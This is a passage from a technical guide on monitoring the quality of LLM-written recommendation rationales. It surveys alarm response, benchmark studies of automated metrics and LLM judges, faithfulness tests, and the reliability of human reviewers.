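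Researchers who simulate a break choose when it starts, how large it is and which measurements it affects. In the question-answering experiment, the harmful inputs were questions that another model had already failed. In the Spotify simulation, the relationship between score and benefit bent at a fixed point and stayed that way. A gentler bend would have taken longer to detect, and one that reversed after two rounds might have gone unnoticed. The 96% is therefore the detection rate for one particular break, not for future problems in general.

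Simulations also give the monitor correct labels and let the researcher check whether each alarm was true. In a real service, the reviewers may miss the same errors as the judge, in which case none of the monitors in this section would raise an alarm. The hospital notes contain real errors, but because they are a fixed collection, they show only that an auditor can find weak categories, not how quickly anyone would notice a new one.

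Real changes may also overlap, as when a new model goes live in the same week as a batch of holiday films and an unannounced update to the judge. Simulations can compare monitors under identical conditions and expose designs that can't work, like the cheaper monitor at Spotify. But to learn how often real faults occur and how long they last, operators would have to record their own incidents, including those that users found first.

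### Responding to an alarm

The first step is to confirm the alarm with a fresh random sample from the same week's output. The sample that set off the alarm is a poor guide to the size of the problem. If the true failure rate is 3%, for example, a chart with a trigger of 14 gives an alarm only when the sample shows 4.7% or more. In a fresh sample of 300, the chance of 11 or more bad rationales is 4% if the rate is still 2%, 29% if it is 3% and 89% if it is 5%. A low count therefore makes a large rise unlikely but is weak evidence against a small one. An operator who uses an e-process can add the new labels to the running bet, because its guarantee holds no matter when reviewers stop. Re-scoring the anchors shows whether the judge has changed.

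If the alarm concerns prescriptions, the operator should consider holding back the affected recommendations while waiting for confirmation, since even a few days' delay in acting could harm a patient. For film rationales, waiting usually does little harm.

If the fresh sample confirms the rise, reviewers use the written reasons for failure from both samples to choose slices for targeted review, such as genres, user groups or prompt types. They then estimate the failure rate in each chosen slice by reviewing a random sample from it. If 20 of 40 rationales are bad, the slice's failure rate is probably between 35 and 65%. Reviewing a few rationales from neighbouring slices helps show how far the problem extends. If no slice stands out, the cause may be general, such as a worse model, or may be linked to a feature that nobody has recorded.

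To find the cause, the operator reruns the generator on the stored inputs of some bad rationales and changes one thing at a time. If the previous model version writes good rationales from the same inputs, the update is the likely cause. If both versions write bad ones, the operator checks the inputs next, for instance whether the film's record has lost its synopsis. If the rationales are as good as before and only the verdicts have changed, the fault is in the judge or in how reviewers apply the guidelines.

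The operator then fixes the fault or rolls back to an earlier version. Rolling back is usually faster and safer when the cause is a recent update, because the old version's failure rate is known. It doesn't help if the inputs have changed, because the old version never handled the new inputs. In that case the operator can withhold rationales for the slice until a fix is ready.

Finally, reviewers re-test the slice with new texts, because a prompt writer can easily fix the 20 known failures and leave the rest. The test allows one bad rationale, since even a healthy slice has some. If at most one of 46 new texts is bad, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the slice's failure rate is below 10%. A slice whose failure rate is back to 2% will pass this test 77% of the time. The operator also needs a new random sample of the whole output, in case the repair has damaged something else,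 and should restart the control chart or the bet from that point.

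## Benchmark experiments: how well automated metrics find bad rationales

The running example assumes a judge with a catch rate of 60% and a false-flag rate of 2%. Researchers test real judges and simpler metrics on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of rationales whose faults they already know because people labelled them or the researchers planted them.

### Four ways to score one rationale

Suppose a service recommends an invented film with the rationale "A funny holiday romance set in Vermont, directed by Nora Hale." The director is actually Lena Ortiz, but everything else in the rationale is true.

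Text-similarity metrics compare the rationale with a reference text that somebody considers correct. Older metrics count shared words. If the reference is "A funny holiday romance set in Vermont, directed by Lena Ortiz", nine of the rationale's 11 words match, or 82%. An accurate paraphrase, "A Christmas love story full of jokes from Lena Ortiz", matches on only three of its ten words. Newer metrics such as BERTScore represent each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers, pair each word with the closest one in the other text and average the similarities. BERTScore would score the paraphrase higher than a word count does, because "Christmas" is close to "holiday", but a wrong name in an otherwise matching sentence would still lower the score very little.

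A stricter method splits the rationale into statements and checks each one against the evidence. Here an LLM would list four: the film is funny, it is a holiday romance, it takes place in Vermont, and Nora Hale directed it. Precision is the share of the rationale's statements that the evidence supports, in this case 75%. Recall is the share of the statements in the evidence that the rationale covers. Since one false statement makes a rationale bad, an operator should check whether any statement fails instead of relying on the average.

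An entailment model can do the checking with less compute than an LLM. It estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For "Lena Ortiz directed the film" and "Nora Hale directed the film", a good model would give a high probability of contradiction. It is fast enough to compare every statement with every fact in the record, but it can miss the support for statements that follow only from several facts together, such as "the director's second Christmas film".

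An LLM judge can also read the user's history. The rubric, or list of criteria, in the *RecGPT Technical Report* covers relevance, factuality, clarity and safety. For a user interested in outdoor travel, praising a backpack for carrying office documents fails on relevance, and calling it fireproof fails on factuality. Some judges return a pass or fail, and others pick the better of two texts. In the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, LLMs and people rated each explanation on the same five-point scales.

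### High similarity beside low precision

*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tested six rationale generators on five categories of Amazon products: toys, clothes, beauty, sports and mobile phones. For each purchase, an LLM extracted statements from the buyer's own review, and fixed rules assembled them into a reference explanation. For one sweater, the reference explanation was that the buyer would like the cute design but might dislike the cheap material.

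The generated rationales were very similar to these references by BERTScore, with scores from 0.81 to 0.90. When an LLM checked the rationales statement by statement, average precision ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%, and recall from 0.27% to 29.86%. XRec, the newest of the six systems, was among the lowest on similarity but had the highest LLM-checked precision in four of the five categories.

The entailment model gave low scores too, but it ranked some of the systems almost in reverse. These are the precision figures for mobile phones:

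| Generator | Precision by LLM | Precision by entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3% | 10.4% |
| Att2Seq | 28.2% | 11.0% |
| CER | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| PETER | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| PEPLER | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| NRT | 11.1% | 24.8% |

Part of the reason is that the LLM compared each statement with the whole reference, while the entailment model compared it with one reference statement at a time. A generator can also raise its entailment precision by making only a few statements that are common in the data. NRT seems to have done this, since its entailment recall for phones was only 3.7%. Kabongo and Guigue found the LLM's results more stable, but we would need human labels on the same rationales to know which ranking is right.

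These figures aren't failure rates, because the reference contains only what one buyer chose to write. A rationale that correctly calls a jacket waterproof counts as unsupported if the buyer didn't mention rain. In *ALERT*, a benchmark from Amazon and several universities, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to using reviews as references because buyers write them after the purchase and often discuss things like delivery. Some mismatches were real conflicts. In four of the five categories, XRec's statements contradicted the reference more than they agreed with it, even when the metric compared each statement with its best match. But "true to size" may still be right for most people even if one buyer found the shoes too small.

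Most of the generators are also old. NRT and Att2Seq date from 2017, and XRec used Llama 2, an LLM released in 2023. Current systems can do far better, at least by their operators' standards. At the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, human evaluators passed 95.8% of the rationales from RecGPT's tuned generator.

### How often judges agree with people

ALERT needs no reference text. Its two judge models are given the product, the user's purchase history and two rationales, and choose the better rationale on each of four criteria: reasoning, clear language, an engaging narrative and a neutral tone. The majority of the four verdicts determines the overall choice. One judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, writes out its reasoning before choosing. The other, ArmoRM, scores each rationale.

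Three professional annotators compared 88 pairs of rationales. The scoring judge agreed with them on 71% of pairs when Li and colleagues left out ties, and on 54% when a tie was a possible answer. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 71% is at least nine percentage points either way. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so no judge could consistently match them.

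Agreement with preferences is also a poor measure of whether a judge catches false statements. Three of ALERT's four criteria concern style, so a well-written falsehood can win by three votes to one. In a second experiment that is more useful here, Li and colleagues planted faults in sound rationales and recorded how often each judge preferred the sound version, which a judge would do half the time by guessing.

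| Planted fault | Judge that writes out reasons | Judge that gives scores |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a different product | 98% | 98% |
| Written for a different user | 63% | 56% |
| Written without the user's history | 42% | 43% |
| Contains misinformation | 31% | 87% |
| Full of jargon | 90% | 100% |

Both judges almost always detected the wrong product, which a reader can often spot from the name alone. They were close to chance when the rationale suited a different user, and crowd workers did even worse on those pairs, choosing the sound version in 7% of them. The judges failed more often than they succeeded when the writer had known nothing about the user. Perhaps the most worrying result is that one judge missed most of the misinformation, which an operator could not have learned from the two judges' similar overall agreement with the annotators (67% and 71%).

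These judges are from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Judging the 88 pairs cost $0.09 with the scoring judge and $4.02 with the other, compared with $285 for crowd workers. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $100 with the scoring judge and $4,600 with the other.

Training a judge on human verdicts can help a lot. At Taobao, an untuned Qwen3 model agreed with people on 56.77% of rationales, and a version tuned on their labels agreed on 89.76%. For product tags, where the criteria are more objective, the gain was much smaller, from 87.41% to 93.08%. A judge tends to be biased towards the most common verdict in its training labels, so the RecGPT team keeps examples of the rarer verdict from earlier rounds and removes some of the more common one, preferably older examples. Netflix adjusts its judges' rubrics instead.

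### True of the item but wrong for the user

The weak results on wrong-user rationales suggest that this fault needs its own metric, and Wang built one. Software extracts a list of the features a user praised in past reviews. A feature in a new rationale passes if it is on that list or if its meaning is close enough to the average of the praised features. The second test leaves room for new interests. The metric is the average share of features that fail both tests. For the viewer who likes warm, light-hearted films, "realistic depiction of suffering" would probably fail.

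Wang also built a generator, PURE, and removed parts of it to see what each contributed. On books, when PURE had no database of facts, 42.5% of the features it mentioned were false and 45.2% didn't suit the reader. Giving it all the available facts cut the false features to 11.5% but the unsuitable ones only to 38.5%. When PURE selected facts by how specific they were and how well they suited the reader, the figures fell to 9.8% and 16.8%. G-Refer, an existing system that looks up facts before writing, also produced few false features (11.2%) but many unsuitable ones (45.5%).

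The percentages are shares of features, so the share of bad rationales is higher. If every rationale named three features and faults were independent, a false-feature rate of 11.2% would mean that about 30% of rationales contained at least one false feature.

To check the metric, Wang had 15 graduate students read summaries of users' past reviews and decide which of two rationales suited each user better. Three students judged each of the 450 pairs. The metric's choice matched the majority's on 74.5% of pairs for films, 80.4% for books and 84.2% for the business-review site Yelp. Leaving out ties raised the average to 92.7%. This is good evidence that the metric can distinguish PURE from G-Refer, but those two systems differ widely, and the students were guessing at other people's tastes. It is weaker evidence that the metric can be used to pass or fail a single rationale. The metric also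 favours PURE somewhat, since both reward features that resemble the user's history.

### Thirty-two judges, about two votes

Several judges together catch more bad rationales than one only if they miss different ones. If each of three judges misses 40% of bad rationales independently, all three miss a given bad rationale only 6% of the time (0.4³). If they always miss the same ones, all three miss it 40% of the time, the same as a single judge.

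Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much LLM judges' errors overlap. They gave 32 LLMs three sets of 1,000 items, each item already labelled by 100 people. In two of the sets, the judges had to decide whether one text implies or contradicts another, which is similar to checking a rationale against a film's record. In the third, they had to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. When verdicts were scored only as right or wrong, the 32 judges together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes.

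The standard formula shows how this can happen. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With 32 judges, a correlation of 0.48 is enough to reduce them to two. At that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.1, because the limit is 1/r.

The result depends partly on what the operator wants from the panel. The same 32 judges reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar judges would match only 2.4 to 4.0 people. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was equivalent to about 1.7 votes when scored on right and wrong answers.

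Choosing judges carefully helps more than adding more of them. For panels of five or seven, the most accurate individual models never formed the best panel, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Replacing one or two of them with weaker but less similar models raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56%. The search chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items may be smaller.

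This study did not test recommendation rationales, and the overlap could be different there. Still, a pass from all three judges is much weaker evidence than a pass from three independent checks. If all three miss the same fault in rationales for holiday romances, their agreement adds nothing, and only a human reader or a different kind of check will find it.

### Which items people label

A small random set of human labels can make a judge look much better or worse than it is. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other LLMs to avoid unrepresentative subsets. The method has four steps:

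1. The judge and several other LLMs score every item.
2. Software calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores across the whole set.
3. It draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one in which that correlation is closest to the figure for the whole set.
4. People label only that subset, and the judge's correlation with their labels becomes the estimate.

The researchers tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, including ratings of medical texts, stories and summaries. With budgets of five to 50 labels, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and matching the accuracy of random selection took 32.5% fewer labels. In one medical example, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50 randomly selected ones, which would save about $1,040 if an expert charged $500 an hour and took five minutes per item.

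The benefit is less certain for a single operator. Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 83.8% of the combinations tested, but beat it in only 53.8% of individual trials. At 50 labels, it beat random selection in about half of the trials. A service that already labels 300 rationales a week would probably gain little from Metric Match.

The method works only if a subset that represents the judge's agreement with other LLMs also represents its agreement with people. If the models share errors, as the 32 judges did, they will agree on exactly the items that people would mark differently. Metric Match also estimates a correlation between ratings, not a catch rate. Unell and colleagues accept some bias in return for a smaller typical error, so the labels aren't a plain random sample, and an operator shouldn't reuse them to estimate the failure rate or to correct that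 estimate for the judge's mistakes.

### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

All the metrics so far compare a rationale with facts about the item or the user. Only a rerun with a changed input can show whether the system acted on those facts, and the rationale should then change along with the recommendation. Suppose a rationale says "because you liked *My Secret Santa*", and the operator deletes that film from the viewing history:

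| Recommendation after the deletion | Rationale after the deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes with it | The film was part of the real reason |
| Stays the same | Gives another reason | The film was unnecessary, or one of several sufficient reasons |
| Stays the same | Still cites the film | The generator isn't using the viewing history |

The operator can also change something that the rationale doesn't mention, such as the viewer's age. If the recommendation changes, the rationale has left out a cause.

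A single deletion may not be enough to displace a recommendation, so it makes sense to also record changes in the recommended item's score or rank. Cahlik and colleagues test deletions before the rationale is written. They find items in the user's history whose removal changes the recommendation, then give an LLM the details of a sample of these items and of the rest of the history, and have it write the rationale. The LLM can still misdescribe the items, but it starts from evidence about the real cause of the recommendation.

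*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested both the decisions and the explanations of a system that reviews money-laundering alerts. When the system only retrieved documents and wrote an explanation, it scored 0.57 on a test that removes a critical piece of evidence and checks whether the rationale and its citations change accordingly. Adding counterfactual checks, which test what would change the decision, raised the score to 0.76. The share of cases in which the system could name a change that reversed the decision rose from 0.41 to 0.58, so even the better version often failed.

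*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests LLMs on clinical cases, points out that a model may be good at citing the right facts but bad at naming a change that would alter its answer, or the reverse. For example, a prescription rationale could correctly cite steady blood pressure even though the model cannot identify which reading would have led it to refuse the renewal. To test a model's claim about what would change its answer, the operator should start a new conversation, because seeing its earlier answer may bias the model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses this procedure and concludes that such claims are unreliable.

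Explanations can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. In one of their seven datasets, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other LLMs then predict its answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

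(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of their errors and scores 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11 to 37%. But about 6 to 15% of each model's explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. It then swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the sexes.

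Explanations from the model that made the decision were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones. In recommenders, one system often ranks the items and a separate LLM writes the rationales. That LLM is explaining another system's decision, so the positive result from Mayne and colleagues may not apply to it.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary use. It samples 30 answers to a prompt, picks out an unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and samples again. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to one in 30, so the names had caused the error. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. If investigating a recommendation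 cost the same, testing all 300 rationales sampled each week would cost $300 to $600.

Thirty runs are enough to show a large effect like this one. If a recommendation appears about half the time, though, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could be due to chance. A recommender that always returns the same list for the same input needs only one rerun per change.

The shortcuts are less promising. Karvonen and colleagues gave an LLM three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped the LLM predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. They also warn against relying on tests in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model admits to using it. One method they cite gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

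*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit LLMs' explanations of themselves, because the tests rest on assumptions that don't hold for these models. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a rationale describes the model's internal reasoning. It matters less to an operator who only wants to know whether the recommendation depended on *My Secret Santa* and who can check that directly with a rerun.

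### From benchmarks to live output

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will find bad rationales when they are rare. RecGPT's tuned judge agreed with people on 89.76% of texts. If 95.8% of live rationales are good, as in the human evaluation of RecGPT's generator, a judge that passed every text would agree with people on 95.8% of them but find none of the bad ones.

If the tuned judge is equally accurate on good and bad rationales, it flags about 3,770 of the 4,200 bad ones in a set of 100,000. It also flags about 9,810 good ones, so only 28% of its flags are correct. The true figures could be better or worse, because the published results don't give separate error rates for good and bad texts. The reported recall is identical to the accuracy, which suggests that it is an average over both. An operator who blocks everything the judge flags would need both error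 rates to know how many good rationales are lost.

Planted faults have a different weakness, in that they cover only the errors somebody thought of. ALERT's 98% for wrong products applies to rationales that its researchers made by swapping products. A real generator might confuse a film with its remake, which is harder to notice, or invent awards, which ALERT's list of faults doesn't include.

The RecGPT team found that new products, changing user behaviour and revised criteria gradually made a fixed judge less reliable. At each major version update, the team therefore has people label recent output, compares their labels with the judge's verdicts, and retrains the judge if the two have diverged. If a new kind of product arrives just after an update, the judge could assess rationales for it wrongly until the next update, unless people also read a random sample in between.

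## Studies of people: how reliably reviewers find bad rationales

Researchers measure LLM judges against human labels, but people also pass bad rationales and fail good ones. Few experiments test trained reviewers on recommendation rationales, so most of the evidence comes from studies of users who rated rationales and of people doing similar work, such as checking facts or screening bags.

### Users liked rationales with invented claims

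Wardatzky and colleagues, whose LLM invented viewing histories when the prompt contained none, also asked 216 people recruited online to rate some of its explanations. Each person saw eight explanations, all written under one of five prompts, and scored them from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as that the explanation was satisfying or made them want to watch the film. Fourteen LLM judges rated explanations from all 18 prompts on the same statements. The table shows the average scores for the five prompts whose explanations people rated.

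| What the prompt contained | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the user is a casual viewer, and a request for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The note about the user and the viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's actual path to the film only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The prompt people liked best gave the model neither the user's history nor any information about the recommender, so any claim about either in the explanation was a guess. The least popular prompt was the only one that disclosed how the recommender had reached the film, for instance that it went from *Interstellar* to *Dark Water* because both are dramas.

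This doesn't prove that people prefer explanations with invented claims, because the top four averages are close together and the explanations based on the path were much shorter, at about one sentence each. Both people and LLMs gave longer texts higher scores. But the invented claims clearly didn't lower the scores much. Of the six statements, people agreed most with the one saying that the explanation would help them notice wrong recommendations (3.78 on average).

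People also disagreed widely with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from 0.043 to 0.111 depending on the prompt. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement among the LLM judges was also low, at 0.213 for the large open models and 0.025 for the small ones.

However, the raters were lay users judging appeal, not trained reviewers checking facts, and the films had been recommended to somebody else. Two people can disagree about whether a text makes them want to see a film without either being wrong, so we can't infer much from an alpha near zero about how often two reviewers with the film's record would agree that a rationale names the wrong director. The study does show that user ratings can't replace a factual check.

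### Experts can agree and still overlook false claims

The evaluators in *HELM* were closer to professional reviewers. Twelve people with graduate-level expertise in film, books or food took a two-hour training course and rated recommendations in sessions of at most 90 minutes. They agreed well on explanation quality, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 (1 is complete agreement). One of their ratings was for faithfulness, which included the absence of made-up claims. The study then checked the claimed attributes against the items' metadata by software:

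| System | Experts' faithfulness rating (of 5) | Claims that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.02 | 81.7% |
| Fixed templates | 3.78 | 97.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.58 | 76.2% |
| P5 | 3.45 | 84.3% |

The experts rated GPT-4 above the templates, although GPT-4's claims failed the check about six times as often. Reviewers can therefore agree and still be wrong, since they may all be responding to the same fluent style.

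*HELM* describes the remaining 18.3% as the share of GPT-4's explanations that contain errors, but its formula measures the share of claims that fail. The formula also seems to count claims that nobody could verify as failures, so some failed claims may be true. If each explanation made three claims and failures were independent, about 45% of explanations would contain at least one failed claim.

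False rationales can also be persuasive. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, cite an online experiment by Danry and colleagues in which inaccurate LLM explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. The paper's own example is a recommender that suggests *The Bourne Identity* because users with similar tastes liked it, while the rationale given is that it is a spy film like the James Bond films the viewer prefers. That description of the film and the viewer's taste may be true, but it is not why the system recommended the film.

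References to the viewer's past seem to be especially effective. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) showed 759 people film recommendations with no explanation, a general one, or one that mentioned films they had seen. Mentioning those films increased people's intention to watch the recommended one. Two experts had checked these explanations beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning films people haven't seen, as if they had, works as well.

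### People miss more when faults are rare

At a failure rate of 2%, a reviewer reads about 49 good rationales for every bad one. Psychologists have studied this situation mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first such experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

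Many later experiments found the same prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could distinguish targets from other objects about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they required much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies reported bigger effects, so publication bias may have inflated it. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2 to 5%, similar to plausible failure rates for rationales.

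Inattention may be part of the reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

It is uncertain how far this applies to rationales. Someone searching a picture can give up before looking at the target, whereas a reviewer can easily read all of a two-sentence rationale. But to notice that a rationale names the wrong director, the reviewer has to check the name against the film's record, and may stop checking after 49 correct names.

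The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that the effect disappeared without feedback. Reviewers of rationales rarely get such feedback, because nobody knows the right answer before they give theirs. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who missed rare fake IDs, makes the same point about identity checks, which wouldn't need a human screener if somebody already knew the truth. A 30% miss rate is therefore a reasonable pessimistic assumption for rationales, but not a forecast.

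### Standards can also become stricter

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to sort items that varied gradually from one category to another. When blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. In the experiment most like reading rationales, participants acted as an ethics board and reviewed written research proposals. According to the Harvard Gazette (2018), they began to reject innocuous proposals when unethical ones became rarer. In the experiments overall, the shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

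Reviewing rationales involves both clear-cut judgments and matters of degree. A wrong release year is wrong however often such errors occur, so the main danger is that reviewers overlook it. But a "weak comparison" between two comedians has no sharp boundary, so reviewers could start rejecting comparisons they would have passed a year earlier.

An operator who fixes the worst comparisons might then see little improvement in the measured failure rate, because reviewers have started flagging milder cases. If reviewers become less attentive instead, the measured rate could fall further than the true one. The operator can tell which is happening by including some anchors, the labelled texts used to check the judge for drift, in each week's reviews.

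The prevalence effect also makes it risky to test reviewers on a balanced set. A reviewer might catch 93% of bad texts on a benchmark where half are bad, the same rate as Wolfe's participants, but far fewer when only one live text in 50 is bad.

### People defer to a verdict shown beside the item

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an LLM's explanation. The researchers introduced this LLM as a different AI checking the answer. They had prompted it to justify the answer, but it sometimes contradicted a wrong one.

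The study reports overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. With 30% of the answers wrong, those two figures give the catch and false-flag rates:

| Shown beside the answer | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| LLM explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

People with the LLM explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. They accepted nearly all the correct answers, so their overall accuracy was still 81%, not significantly below the 86% for people with the full article. They were also just as confident. An operator who measured only accuracy or confidence would not have noticed the problem.

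The task closely resembles checking a rationale against a film's record. But the third group couldn't open the article, so its low catch rate may partly reflect missing evidence. A Google DeepMind experiment helps here because its raters could research everything online. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. They compared several kinds of help from an AI fact-checker on 280 sentences where it had low confidence.

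When the AI was right, showing people its evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to about 86%. When it was wrong, the same display made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. Showing the overall verdict with a confidence score also did harm in those cases. The verdict alone had no statistically clear harmful effect, so the main danger seems to be a verdict shown with support, such as reasoning or a confidence score. LLM judges for rationales often show verdicts this way, giving a pass or fail with a short reason.

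If reviewers see the judge's verdict, their labels are also less useful for checking the judge. Suppose there are 100 bad rationales, and the judge flags 60 and passes 40. Reviewers who can't see the verdicts catch 70% of each group, so they find 42 of the flagged rationales and 28 of the passed ones. The judge's estimated catch rate is 42/70, or 60%, which is correct. If reviewers who see the verdicts catch 90% of the flagged rationales but only 40% of the passed ones, they still find 70, but the judge flagged 54 of them, so its catch rate appears to be 77%. Reviewers who see the verdicts are most likely to miss the faults that the judge always misses.

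A rationale is an argument for the recommendation, so a reviewer may defer to it even without a judge. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Going by the published accuracy figures, people rejected about 47% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 42% when an explanation argued for it, and 53% when an explanation gave arguments on both sides. With 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, differences this small could be due to chance. Still, the low rates show how poorly people judge a claim they can't check.

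### What reviewer error does to 300 reviews

If 1% of rationales are bad, the detection formula gives a 95% chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one. If reviewers catch only 70% of the bad rationales they see, as in the experiment with rare targets, the chance that they mark at least one as bad is 88%. The difference matters little if one example is enough, but recognising a systematic failure takes several. If the bad rationales are all for holiday romances, the chance of catching at least three in a week drops from 58% with perfect reviewers to 35% with a 70% catch rate.

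False flags can do more damage. Suppose reviewers wrongly fail 5% of good rationales. The 300 reviews include about 297 good rationales and three bad ones, so reviewers raise about 15 false flags and two correct ones. About one flag in eight is correct, and the apparent failure rate is between 5% and 6% instead of 1%.

A trigger set for perfect reviewers also stops working. At the usual failure rate of 2%, these reviewers would flag about 19 rationales a week, so a trigger of 12 would go off almost every week. The operator could raise the trigger, but a rise in the true failure rate from 2% to 3% would add only two flags a week, while a rise in the false-flag rate from 5% to 6% would add three. The chart would then respond more to a change in the reviewers than in the rationales.

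These calculations use one catch rate for all faults, but real catch rates depend on the fault. A reviewer may notice nearly every clumsy sentence but almost no invented preferences. If the service's main systematic failure is inventing preferences, 300 reviews are much less useful than the average catch rate suggests.

### Showing the source facts

Direct evidence supports putting the film's record and the viewer's history beside the rationale. In DeepMind's experiment, a list of search results with selected quotations was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on the difficult sentences. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the AI's own verdict (which people didn't see) was right, and didn't fall when it was wrong. Search results without the quotations made no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from choosing the relevant passage.

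Other studies had broadly similar results. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), the evidence behind the AI's answer mattered most to participants, whether or not they also saw an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

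Short extracts led people to reject 16% of correct answers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, perhaps because the three paragraphs sometimes didn't include the confirming evidence. For answers that combined several facts, people were most accurate with the full article, though the difference from the extracts wasn't statistically significant. For rationales, it makes sense to show the relevant fields first and let reviewers open the whole record.

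The benefit may also fade with experience. Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters, who had practised in the meantime, and found that unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Selected evidence no longer improved accuracy on difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. An operator should therefore repeat such a test from time to time.

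### Hiding the judge's verdict

The same experiments strongly support hiding the verdict and its reasons until the reviewer has decided. This takes almost no extra effort and keeps the human labels independent. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people over-relied on an AI's advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. The operator can then reveal the verdict and let the reviewer reconsider, as long as the system stores the first answer and uses only that to measure the judge.

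Hiding the judge's verdict doesn't work if reviewers can guess it. When a batch contains only flagged rationales, reviewers can infer that the judge failed every one. Mixing in rationales that the judge passed solves this, and the operator needs labels on those anyway.

Showing arguments for both verdicts is a less convincing alternative. It gave the highest catch rate in the study by Palod and colleagues, but the differences were small. In DeepMind's experiment, two opposing AI arguments neither misled nor helped raters.

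### Several reviewers

With three reviewers per text, the result depends on how the operator combines their verdicts. The table gives average counts, assuming a random sample of 300 from output that is 1% bad, which would contain three bad rationales on average. It also assumes that each reviewer independently catches 70% of bad texts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| Rule | Bad rationales caught | Good rationales flagged | Chance of catching at least one |
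|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.1 | 15 | 88% |
| Majority of three | 2.4 | 2 | 91% |
| Any one of three | 2.9 | 42 | 95% |

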